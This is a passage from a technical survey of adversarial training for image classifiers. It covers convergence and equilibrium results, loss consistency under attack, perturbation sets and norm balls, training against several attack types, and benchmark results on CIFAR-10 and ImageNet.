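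Liang and colleagues also state a version of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks. It still requires at least one truly optimal change, as well as Clarke regularity, which roughly means that the kinks may bend upwards, like |θ|, but not downwards, like −|θ|. A network with ReLUs and weights of both signs can easily have both kinds of kink, so even this more general theorem is not guaranteed to apply to ordinary networks.

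It is hard to know how far from the maximum real searches stop. Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks for much longer than usual on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a collection of larger photographs. The number of steps an attack needed to find its best result varied widely between images, and the default limits often stopped it too soon. Searches during training are far shorter still. But late improvements can be tiny, and Gowal and colleagues found little benefit from training with more than ten steps. Liang and colleagues recommend a solver that checks whether the slope has levelled off before it stops. This check can detect that a search is ending too early, but the point x = 0 in their own example would pass it.

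### Refitting completely instead of taking small steps

The trainer could also complete the outer minimisation after each search, instead of taking one small step. It would hold the changed inputs fixed, train until it has the best classifier for them, and then search again. Game theorists call this alternating best responses, because each player in turn makes the best reply to the other's last move. Balcan and colleagues prove that this procedure may never converge, even for a linear classifier with an exact attack.

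The linear example, now with thirty weak features instead of twenty, shows how this happens. The refit minimises the support vector machine objective, which is the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. If the penalty is strong enough to keep every margin below 1, the best weight for each feature is proportional to the average of y times that feature over the attacked data. The table leaves out the common factor.

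| Round | strong feature after attack | weak features after attack | new strong weight | new weak weights | clean margin | attacked margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fit to clean data | – | – | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8y | −0.1y | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.8y | 0.3y | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0.8y | −0.1y | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.26 |

In round 1, the attack pushes the weak features past zero, so the refit gives them negative weights. The attacker then pushes them the other way, to 0.3y, and the refit makes the weights positive again. This cycle repeats forever. Every classifier in the cycle is correct on clean data and wrong under attack, and in this example the classifier was better before the first round.

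Balcan and colleagues prove the general rule behind the cycle. Call a feature non-robust if the attacker can shift it by at least its mean. A positive weight on such a feature becomes zero or negative in the next round, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights stay large and never converge. In an experiment on 10,000 artificial training points, the weights kept fluctuating, and the classifier labelled every clean test input correctly but was robust on none of them.

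Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Here the attacker shifts the strong feature by the full 0.2 but each weak feature by only 0.1, just enough to bring its average to zero. The weak features then carry no information, so the best classifier gives them zero weight. Changes to the weak features then have no effect on the score, so the attacker gains nothing by shifting them differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists in their setting, that its classifier gives zero weight to every non-robust feature, and that all equilibria share the same classifier.

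Alternation misses the equilibrium because the attacker there shifts each weak feature by half the radius, and an attack that always uses the whole radius never does this. The equilibrium also involves the kind of tie that caused trouble for Danskin's theorem, because at zero weight every shift of a weak feature gives the same loss. A shift of −0.2y leaves the feature at −0.1y, which would lead the trainer to a negative weight, while a shift of +0.2y leaves it at 0.3y, which would lead to a positive one. If the attacker mixes three parts of the first shift with one part of the second, the feature averages zero and the trainer has no reason to change the weight.

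Small steps avoid the worst of this. When a weak weight is just above zero, the update lowers it at a rate of 0.1, and when it is just below, the update raises it at a rate of 0.3. The weight therefore ends up jittering around zero by less than a third of the step size, and it shrinks to zero if the step size does. The result of Balcan and colleagues is therefore mainly a reason to avoid training for long on old adversarial examples, and much less a reason to expect ordinary adversarial training to cycle.

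Pinot and colleagues had earlier found that no equilibrium exists between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker. They assumed that the attacker leaves an input alone when the attack would not change the decision, whereas PGD raises the loss whether or not the decision changes.

A much more general balance exists if the classifier can be any function. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) extends a theorem by Pydi and Jog on this point. In the theorem, the attacker moves first and shifts the data of each class by at most ε, possibly sending some copies of an input one way and some another. The classifier then makes its best reply. The attacker can force the same error rate in this order as when moving second. In the opening example with two parameter settings, moving first left the attacker 0.1 worse off, but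 there the attacker couldn't split copies of an input in this way and the trainer had only two choices. The theorem guarantees that a best classifier exists, but not that gradient descent on a network's parameters will find it.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, gives one of the few positive results for networks trained by gradient steps. It bounds the number of steps that adversarial training takes, counting both the attack and the update, for two-layer networks of any width and from any starting point. The attacker maximises the usual loss reflected through the origin, which for the logistic loss is −ln(1 + exp(margin)). The reflected loss is steepest where the classifier is right by a wide margin, so the attack doesn't stall as it can on the usual loss, which is almost flat there. The proof requires data that a linear classifier could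 separate, so it doesn't cover the cases where a network is needed.

### Does a low robust loss mean few errors?

If the outer minimisation brings the robust loss close to zero, few inputs can have adversarial examples, because each adversarial example has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. But in many problems no classifier has a robust loss anywhere near zero. We then need to know whether a classifier with close to the lowest possible robust loss also has close to the lowest possible error rate under attack.

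Frank and Niles-Weed call a loss with this property adversarially consistent. Their definition, for two classes, requires that for every data distribution, any sequence of score functions whose robust loss approaches its minimum also has an error rate under attack that approaches its minimum. The score functions may be any functions, so whether a loss is consistent doesn't depend on the limits of a particular network.

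Without an attacker, any convex loss that slopes downwards at a margin of zero is consistent, including the hinge and logistic losses. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) show in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent under attack.

For a counterexample, suppose both classes are equally common and have exactly the same distribution, within a ball so small that the attacker can move any point in it to any other. No classifier can have an error rate below 50%, and one that always gives the same answer achieves this. With the logistic loss, the lowest robust loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which a score of zero everywhere attains. (A score of exactly zero counts as class −1.) Now suppose the score is +0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker moves every input of class −1 to the centre and every input of class +1 away from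 it. Every decision is now wrong, but the robust loss is only 0.698. With scores of ±0.001 it is 0.694. Shrinking the scores further brings the robust loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the error rate stays at 100%, twice its minimum.

This problem does not arise without an attacker, because the oscillating score would still get half of the inputs right. One can then also find the best score for each input separately, which makes proofs easy. This method no longer works with an attacker, because the worst loss at one input depends on the scores all around it. Meunier and colleagues use "calibration" for the property that one can check input by input, and point out that it need not guarantee consistency under attack. They also note that published papers contradict one another, partly because of small differences in definitions. For example, some papers count a score of exactly zero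 as an error for both classes, which Meunier and colleagues argue can make the results inaccurate.

Frank and Niles-Weed found exactly which losses are consistent. Write φ(m) for the loss at margin m. Under mild assumptions, the loss is adversarially consistent if and only if, for some margin m,

½ φ(m) + ½ φ(−m) < φ(0)

In words, when the classes are evenly mixed, committing to an answer must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss can't satisfy this, since its average at m and −m is never below its value at the midpoint. The ρ-margin loss does satisfy it. This loss is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. It equals 1 at a margin of zero, but its average at ρ and −ρ is ½. In the counterexample, the oscillating score then has a robust loss of 1, twice the minimum of ½, so training that gets near the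 minimum can't produce that score. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(m)) fails the condition, but shifting it to the right, to 1/(1 + exp(m − τ)) with τ > 0, satisfies it. Meunier and colleagues had proposed such shifted losses and conjectured that they were consistent.

The ρ-margin loss is flat for negative margins, so an input that the attack pushes well across the boundary contributes no gradient, the same defect that made the error rate useless for training. The shifted sigmoid has a slope everywhere, but the slope becomes tiny for inputs far on the wrong side, where cross-entropy has its largest gradients. The theory therefore doesn't show that practitioners would do better to switch from cross-entropy to these losses.

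The counterexample also requires perfectly balanced classes. If 60% of the inputs belong to class +1, the lowest robust loss falls to 0.673, at a constant score of about 0.41. Any score function that changes sign within the ball has a robust loss of at least 0.693, so training that gets below that value produces a classifier that always answers +1. This is the best robust classifier, even though it is wrong on 40% of inputs. Frank later proved more generally that, for continuous data distributions and under reasonable assumptions, a convex loss works whenever the best robust classifier is essentially unique. It is not unique in the balanced case, because "always +1" and "always −1" are equally good and disagree on every input.

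Consistency concerns only the limit, so it doesn't bound the excess error rate when the loss is still 0.01 above its minimum. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the excess error rate is at most proportional to the excess loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) derives similar bounds for a wider range of losses.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares a classifier with the best one in its own family, such as linear classifiers or networks with one hidden layer, instead of with all functions. Under mild assumptions that most families in use satisfy, it proves that no useful bound of this kind exists for the worst-case versions of convex losses or of the unshifted sigmoid. It does obtain bounds for the ρ-margin loss, both for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer. The negative result doesn't contradict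 Frank's, because a bound in this sense has to hold for every distribution, so a single balanced case like the one above rules it out. For someone training on one particular dataset, it is more useful to know how often the two classes are evenly matched once the attacker has moved them.

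## The perturbation set: what the attacker may change

In adversarial training, the inner search must return a change inside the perturbation set S. S also determines which changes should not affect the trained model's output, because training keeps the label the same for every change in S. Finally, S defines the robustness that a developer can claim afterwards, so accuracy under attack is meaningless unless the limit is stated. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access to the network and may change each value by up to 0.031.

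Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture which images look alike to a person, but the search works best when S has a simple shape. They settled for a limit on how much each pixel may change and left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

### Norm balls and how PGD stays inside them

A norm ball contains every change whose size in some norm is at most ε. The three common ones limit the largest change to any single value, the Euclidean length of the change, or the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). Each ball requires its own PGD projection and step. The step is the one that raises the loss fastest for its size in that norm. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) set out the standard versions in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. The last column below shows the result of applying each projection to the change (0.5, −0.3, 0.1).

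| Ball | step of size α | projection | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-value limit of 0.2 | move every value by α along the sign of its gradient | cut each value back to the limit | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) |
| Euclidean limit of 0.3 | move a distance α along the gradient | shrink all values by the same factor | (0.25, −0.15, 0.05) |
| L1 limit of 0.5 | move only the value with the largest gradient, by α | shrink all values by the same amount, stopping at zero | (0.35, −0.15, 0) |

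The L1 step is slow because it changes one value out of thousands. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) instead change all the values whose gradients are above a chosen percentile. Maini and colleagues change between 5 and 20 values at a time.

The changed image must also stay within the valid pixel range. Liang and colleagues note that, with a Euclidean limit, one can first clip the pixel values to that range and then shrink the change to meet the limit. The result always satisfies both limits, though it may not be the nearest point that does.

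### No ball covers the others

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, the largest possible change has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. But the largest Euclidean ball that fits inside this set of allowed changes has a radius of only 8/255, about 0.03, because a larger ball would include changes that exceed the limit on a single value. Robustness under the per-value limit therefore guarantees very little under a Euclidean limit.

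Maini and colleagues used three limits on CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The next table gives the largest change that each limit permits by each of the three measures.

| Limit | change to one value | Euclidean length | sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 on each value | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92 |
| Euclidean length of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1 norm of 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Each set permits some changes that exceed both of the other limits. For example, the L1 attacker can change four pixels from black to white.

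Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each set separately, and then on all three together using three methods. They tested 1,000 images with many attacks, including gradient-free ones, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | clean | per-value | Euclidean | L1 | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-value only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
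| Euclidean only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst attack | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average over attacks | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Combined step | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The network trained under the per-value limit also does well under the Euclidean limit, but it loses most of its robustness under L1 changes. The L1-trained network is not robust even to L1 changes. It classified 69.1% of images correctly under L1 PGD, the attack used in training, but only 8.4% under a gradient-free attack, which points to gradient masking.

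Robustness to one set can also conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for the problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. In the noise-free version, a limit of 0.2 per feature lets an attacker turn the weak features from 0.1y into −0.1y, and an L1 limit of 2 lets an attacker turn the strong feature from 1.0y into −1.0y. An input whose strong feature is +1.0 and whose weak features are all −0.1 could therefore come from class +1 after the first attack or from class −1 after the second. Whichever class the classifier picks, one of the two attacks succeeds, so its error rate averaged over both is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

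### Training on several sets at once

If a classifier should be robust to several perturbation sets, S can be their union, which contains every change that belongs to at least one of them. The min-max formula stays the same, and only the search changes. Tramèr and Boneh propose two methods. The "worst attack" method runs a separate search in each set and trains on the result with the highest loss. This would solve the inner problem exactly if each search found its true maximum. The "average" method trains on the results of all the searches, which minimises the average loss over the sets instead of the worst. Both methods need a full search for every set.

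Maini and colleagues combine the sets within a single search, which they call multi steepest descent. From the current change d, each round works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss once.
2. Use it to take a per-value step, a Euclidean step and an L1 step, each starting from d.
3. Project each result onto its own ball.
4. Keep whichever of the three has the highest loss as the new d.

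The search can therefore move from one ball to another. Over 50 rounds, it needs 50 backward passes, plus three forward passes per round to compare the losses. Separate searches need 140 backward passes with the default settings that Maini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

In the table, the combined step reaches 47.0% accuracy against all three sets. No network there exceeds 50.7% under the per-value limit alone, so adding the other two sets lowered accuracy by less than four points. The proof that two sets can conflict completely seems to describe an extreme case.

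The comparison with the simpler methods is harder to judge, because their results depend heavily on tuning. The worst-attack method beat the average method on MNIST but lost to it on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues got the best results from both on CIFAR-10 only after reducing the Euclidean radius in training from 0.5 to 0.3. When they used the architecture and smaller limits of Tramèr and Boneh, with only a per-value and an L1 set, the combined step reached 63.2%, against the 61.1% Tramèr and Boneh had reported for the worst-attack method. The combined step's lead may therefore be small when the sets are small and the alternative is well tuned.

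On MNIST, the combined step reached 58.4% against all three sets, the worst-attack method 42.1% and the average method 34.9%. Gradient masking explains part of the difference. Tramèr and Boneh found that some first-layer units in a network trained with a per-value limit of 0.3 output zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so a per-value attacker cannot switch these units on, while a Euclidean attacker can do so by raising a few pixels to 0.9. But the gradient is zero until a pixel passes 0.3, so it gives a gradient search no direction toward this change. Networks trained on all three sets learned the same units. They seemed to resist Euclidean and L1 attacks during training but failed under gradient-free attacks. Training with strong multi-step attacks can therefore produce gradient masking too, at least when S contains more than one kind of change.

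### How large the radius should be

If the radius is too small, real attacks fall outside the set, and training is unlikely to protect against them because robustness tends to end close to the training radius. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note that an MNIST network trained at radius 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

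If the radius is too large, the set includes changes that alter the true label. At the extreme, a per-value limit of 0.5 or more lets the attacker turn any image uniform grey. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that, when the permitted change is large, accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes.

Conflicts can begin at a much smaller radius. If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every value, the image halfway between them lies in both perturbation sets, and training pushes the classifier to give it two different labels. On MNIST this rarely happens when ε is below 0.5, because nearly all the pixels are black or white. If they were all exactly 0 or 1, a classifier could undo any change of up to 0.4 by rounding each pixel, and would be as accurate under attack as on clean digits. But a person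 doesn't round pixels, and may see a different digit in the grey strokes the attacker added.

### When the label changes and the decision does not

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on people. They call an input an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of the usual kind, if a change within the limit alters its true class but not the model's decision.

To make such examples automatically, they searched the data for the digit of another class closest to a test digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to resemble it. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a per-value limit of 0.3, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new class for 21% of the automatic examples. This rose to 37% with a limit of 0.4, and was 88% for the hand-made examples.

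They tested the examples on a network certified to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic examples at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as the certificate suggests, but agreed with the human labelers only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies to every image in the perturbation set.

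A network with ordinary training did better, but it still agreed with people on only 33% of the automatic examples at 0.3 that had changed their minds. A network trained with PGD at 0.3 never agreed with them. These percentages rest on only about twenty digits, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on examples with larger changes. A small radius therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the network also becomes insensitive to changes larger than the radius, mostly without becoming robust to them.

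This does not show up in normal test accuracy, because MNIST contains features that still predict the label after large changes but have little to do with what defines a digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. Tramèr and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by also shifting and rotating the digits during training. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

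MNIST is an unusually simple case, and most work on colour photographs uses smaller radii. But Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that changes of 32/255 can gradually turn images of one class into another. Some of the accuracy in Lin's comparison of one-step methods at 32/255 may therefore come from classifiers failing to respond to changes that alter an image's class.

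No choice of radius fully solves the problem if the norm is a poor measure of similarity. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise too faint to see. Both changes have the same Euclidean size, so a radius large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple. They also prove that it would be as hard to construct a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes as to construct a perfect classifier, because with such a distance one could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

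### A radius for each example

Even with a good distance, a single radius may not suit every image, since some are much more ambiguous than others. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, replace the fixed radius with one that depends on the image and on the current network. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the decision on x wrong. (Ding and colleagues call this distance the margin, which in the rest of this text is a difference between scores.) MMA, short for "max-margin adversarial", solves

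min over θ of [ sum over correctly classified x of max(0, r_max − r(x)) + β × sum over misclassified x of L(f(x), y) ]

The first term pushes the decision boundary away from each correctly classified image until the distance reaches r_max. The second term, weighted by β, applies ordinary training to the images that the network still gets wrong.

r(x) is itself the result of a search, so it is not obvious how to increase it by gradient descent. Ding and colleagues show that it is enough to find the smallest successful change and lower the loss at that point. Suppose the difference between the scores is 0.3 − 2t at distance t from the image along the worst direction. The boundary is then at t = 0.15. If an update raises the difference by 0.1 around that point, the boundary moves out to t = 0.2. For smooth losses with a single smallest change, Ding and colleagues prove that the gradient of r(x)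 with respect to the parameters is proportional to the gradient of the loss at the changed input, much as in Danskin's theorem.

Training with a fixed radius pushes the network to classify every image correctly under all perturbations up to size ε, even where that may be impossible. MMA training instead uses perturbations that reach the network's current decision boundary. Ding and colleagues report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it matched the best networks trained with a well-chosen fixed radius, and that the results depended little on its settings. But it doesn't solve the problem of label-changing perturbations, because r_max is still one number for all images, and r(x) measures where the network's decision changes, which may be far beyond the point where the true label changes.

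### Sets that are not norm balls

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels a lot but leaves its content the same. An attacker can search a set of rotations and shifts without a gradient or projection, because the set has only three parameters, the angle and the two shifts. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, and tested their networks on a grid of combinations within those limits.

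On CIFAR-10, they combined this set with a per-value limit of 4/255. A network trained only on changes within the per-value limit had 71.0% robust accuracy against those changes, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose either kind of change. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had no robustness to changes within the per-value limit. Training on the worse of the two attacks gave 65.7% robust accuracy against an attacker who could choose either. Rotations left black corners in these images, so a program could have recognised most rotated images immediately and passed them to a specialised network, but adversarial training did not produce this strategy.

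An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for instance by using half the allowed rotation and half the per-value limit. With two norm balls and a linear classifier, mixing doesn't help the attacker, because the effect on the score is a weighted average of the two separate effects and can't exceed the larger one. Consistent with this, mixing per-value and L1 changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing rotations and per-value changes lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. A network can therefore classify an image correctly under either kind of change alone but misclassify it under a smaller amount of both.

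A perceptual distance is meant to measure directly how different two images look, usually by comparing the values inside a neural network when it processes them. Liang and colleagues point out that for such distances, and for most unusual norms, there is no formula for projecting onto the nearest permitted point, so standard PGD does not apply. The attacker can instead subtract a penalty for the distance from the objective, but the search may then end outside the permitted set. Liang and colleagues use a general solver for constrained problems, which needs only a distance that is differentiable almost everywhere and reports how far its answer violates the limit. They let it run for up to 400 iterations, far more than the ten or so steps usual in training, so it is more practical for testing finished networks. Because the distance comes from a neural network, it may also misjudge some differences.

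One can also learn the set from data. A generative network g takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed image, such as the same scene in different light. The set consists of all outputs g(x, z) for which the norm of z is at most ε. This restores the simple projection, because the search updates z by backpropagating through g and shrinks z whenever its norm exceeds ε. But the set contains only what g can produce. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) criticises earlier attacks of this kind because one type of generator worked only for simple images and another was unstable to train.

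### Attacks that were absent from training

Real attackers do not have to stay inside the set the trainer chose. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* introduces ImageNet-UA, which tests classifiers against attacks outside the norm balls at several strengths. One attack adds snow to a photograph and uses gradients to choose the snowflakes. Random snow barely affects classifiers, while optimised snow causes confident errors even though its flakes are fainter.

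Maini and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on common corruptions such as noise, blur and compression, which were not optimised against the networks. An ordinary network classified 66.0% of these images correctly, the network trained with the combined step 74.2%, and the one trained on the Euclidean set alone 82.7%. Training on more sets therefore did not make the network more robust to changes outside them, though the Euclidean-trained network also had much higher accuracy on clean images.

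Another test on MNIST left the Euclidean set out of the combined step and then attacked the network with Euclidean changes. Its accuracy under PGD was only 2 points lower than with all three sets. This is weak evidence of transfer to an unseen attack, because withstanding the other two sets can already give some protection against Euclidean changes. If a linear classifier withstands both an L1 limit of 10 and a per-value limit of 0.3, its clean margin exceeds both 10 times its largest absolute weight and 0.3 times the sum of its absolute weights. Multiplying these two bounds shows that the squared margin exceeds 3 times the squared Euclidean length of the weight vector w. The classifier therefore withstands any Euclidean change up to √3 ≈ 1.73, close to the limit of 2.0 used in the test. The test also relied on PGD alone, on a dataset where gradient masking is common.

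Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, used no norm limits. They tested 36 image models on random perturbations, overlaid geometric patterns, inserted objects, corruptions and changes of artistic style. The attacks' average success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data. DINOv2-G, trained on carefully selected, unlabeled images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%.

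Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three copies of ResNet50, a standard image network, on photographs, half of which carried a geometric pattern. The networks became more robust to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. This training involved no inner search for the most harmful pattern, so it doesn't show how far the benefits of full adversarial training would carry over to new patterns. To check that the patterns left the true labels intact, they asked six people to sort such images into ten classes. The participants averaged over 93% correct even with the most opaque patterns, but the ten classes were much easier to tell apart than the thousand the models normally distinguish.

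## What the method achieves on image classifiers, and what it costs

Researchers mostly compare adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, using attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The best accuracy under these attacks rose from about 44% for a network published in 2017 to about 75% in 2024. An ordinary network scores 0%. But adversarially trained networks make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images, and researchers still disagree about how much of this loss of accuracy is avoidable.

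### How to measure robust accuracy

Measured robust accuracy gets closer to its true value when several attacks are combined, counting an image as robust only if none of them fools the network on it. Suppose that, out of ten test images, one attack fools the network on images 1 to 4 and another on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but the network resists both attacks on only four images, so the combined figure is 40%.

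AutoAttack does this with the four attacks described earlier: two versions of APGD, the boundary search FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, so it can succeed when misleading gradients make the other three fail.

Before AutoAttack, the inventors of a defence usually chose the attack used to test it, including the step size and number of steps, and a weak choice made the defence look good. AutoAttack has fixed settings, so nobody has to tune it and results from different papers are comparable.

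The public leaderboard RobustBench collects these results. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed each network's clean accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture and place of publication, and whether its training used extra data. Several published defences ranked at the bottom, next to the ordinary network. ClusTR had 91.0% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, and another defence, which regularises the network's gradients, had 93.8% and 0.3%. Carlini's *Initial Query* uses a later copy of the table as a test question for language models. That copy also gives the lowest robust accuracy known from any attack and flags networks on which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

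A fixed test like AutoAttack may lead people to design defences that resist its four attacks and little else. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, therefore invites results from adaptive attacks, each built to break a particular defence. These take a lot of work and can't be standardised, so they supplement AutoAttack rather than replace it.

### The 2017 baseline

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. For the last row, they computed the attacks on a separately trained copy of the network, as an attacker without access to the parameters might.

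| | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training, clean | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| PGD training, clean | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| PGD training, FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD training, strongest attack | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD training, strongest attack from a copy | 95.7 | 64.2 |

On MNIST, adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced clean accuracy by eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues called this result "still far from satisfactory". Their testing has held up well, though. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network at 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below their own figure.

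They also found that the network has to be large enough. On MNIST, they started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks easily learned to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD, they gave the same answer for every digit.

The min-max objective may explain why a small network can learn to ignore the image. A network that always gives each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10 has a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and no attack can raise it. If a small network can't get its loss on attacked digits below 2.30 by classifying them, ignoring the image is the better solution. Mądry and colleagues use points that a straight line can separate to illustrate why robustness needs a larger network. If each point is replaced by a square containing all its permitted changes, the line cuts through some of the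 squares, and only a more complicated boundary separates them. In their experiments, the loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew.

### Larger networks and more images

By 2020, Gowal and colleagues had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 57.2% without extra data and 65.9% with it, mostly by combining known improvements. They first tested each one separately on a network with 36 million parameters. The table shows robust accuracy and the change in percentage points.

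| | CIFAR-10 only | with 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 50.8 | 58.4 |
| TRADES loss | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| averaging the parameters over recent updates | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| SiLU units instead of ReLUs | +0.8 | +1.1 |

SiLU resembles the ReLU but is smooth. Other smooth functions didn't reliably help, so smoothness alone can't explain why SiLU does.

The extra images made by far the largest difference, 7.6 points. They came from a huge collection of small web pictures without reliable labels, so an ordinary classifier labelled them first. In Gowal and colleagues' new selection, the result rose from 57.3% with 200,000 images to 59.1% with 500,000, then fell slightly to 58.9% with a million. They had taken the images that looked most like CIFAR-10 classes first, so each further batch was less relevant.

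The final networks had 267 million parameters. Without extra data, the three smaller changes in the table account for 3.3 points of the 6.4-point improvement, if their effects add. Most of the rest presumably came from the larger network. Depth helped more than width. Of two networks with about the same training time, the deeper one was more robust by 1.0 point without extra data and by 0.7 points with it.

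Later work replaced web images with synthetic ones from generative models. In 2023, two groups used 50 million of these and reached 70.7% and 71.1%. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data, so a model listed on the leaderboard as using "no extra data" can have trained on a thousand times as many images as the 50,000 in the original training set.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their largest network on 500 million samples and reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. They also showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data used to train them. A network with less than a third of the parameters of the 70.7% network reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same computation, because it could train on more images.

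### The best results so far

*VanillaBench*, a comparison by Bunzel from July 2026, found no network on RobustBench newer than 2024. The top entries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a collection of photographs in a thousand classes) use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. On CIFAR-10, the top network has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with the smaller radius of 4/255, the figures are 78.8% and 62.1%. The CIFAR-10 network has the same architecture as the largest one from Bartoldson and colleagues, so MeanSparse probably added about 1.6 points to theirs. Newer networks that aren't on the leaderboard may do better.

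Results without additional images are much lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales the outputs of some of the network's units. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, the module raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1% to 58.7%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose only from 44.3% to 47.3%, and clean accuracy fell slightly, from 85.0% to 84.4%. The gap between accuracy under the two attacks grew from about 5 points to 11, which suggests gradient masking, although Gonçalves and colleagues kept the module differentiable to avoid this.

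Adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method that also applies a damaging change to the network's parameters during each training step, does better than that on a similar small network. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 50.1% for it under AutoAttack and 49.4% for SOVR, a 2023 method. The training settings may differ between the two papers, so small differences mean little. Still, most of the rise towards 75% seems to have come from larger networks and synthetic images, and much less from better use of the original 50,000 photographs.

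### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, practitioners often keep going long after a network fits its training images perfectly, because its accuracy on new images tends to hold steady or improve. Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained networks with PGD and followed the robust loss on training and test images. Both fell at first. After the trainer reduced the size of the parameter steps for the first time, the test loss soon began to rise, while the training loss kept falling. They found the same pattern, called robust overfitting, on several datasets, architectures and perturbation sets. (It is not the same as catastrophic overfitting, which destroys robustness to multi-step attacks on training images too.)

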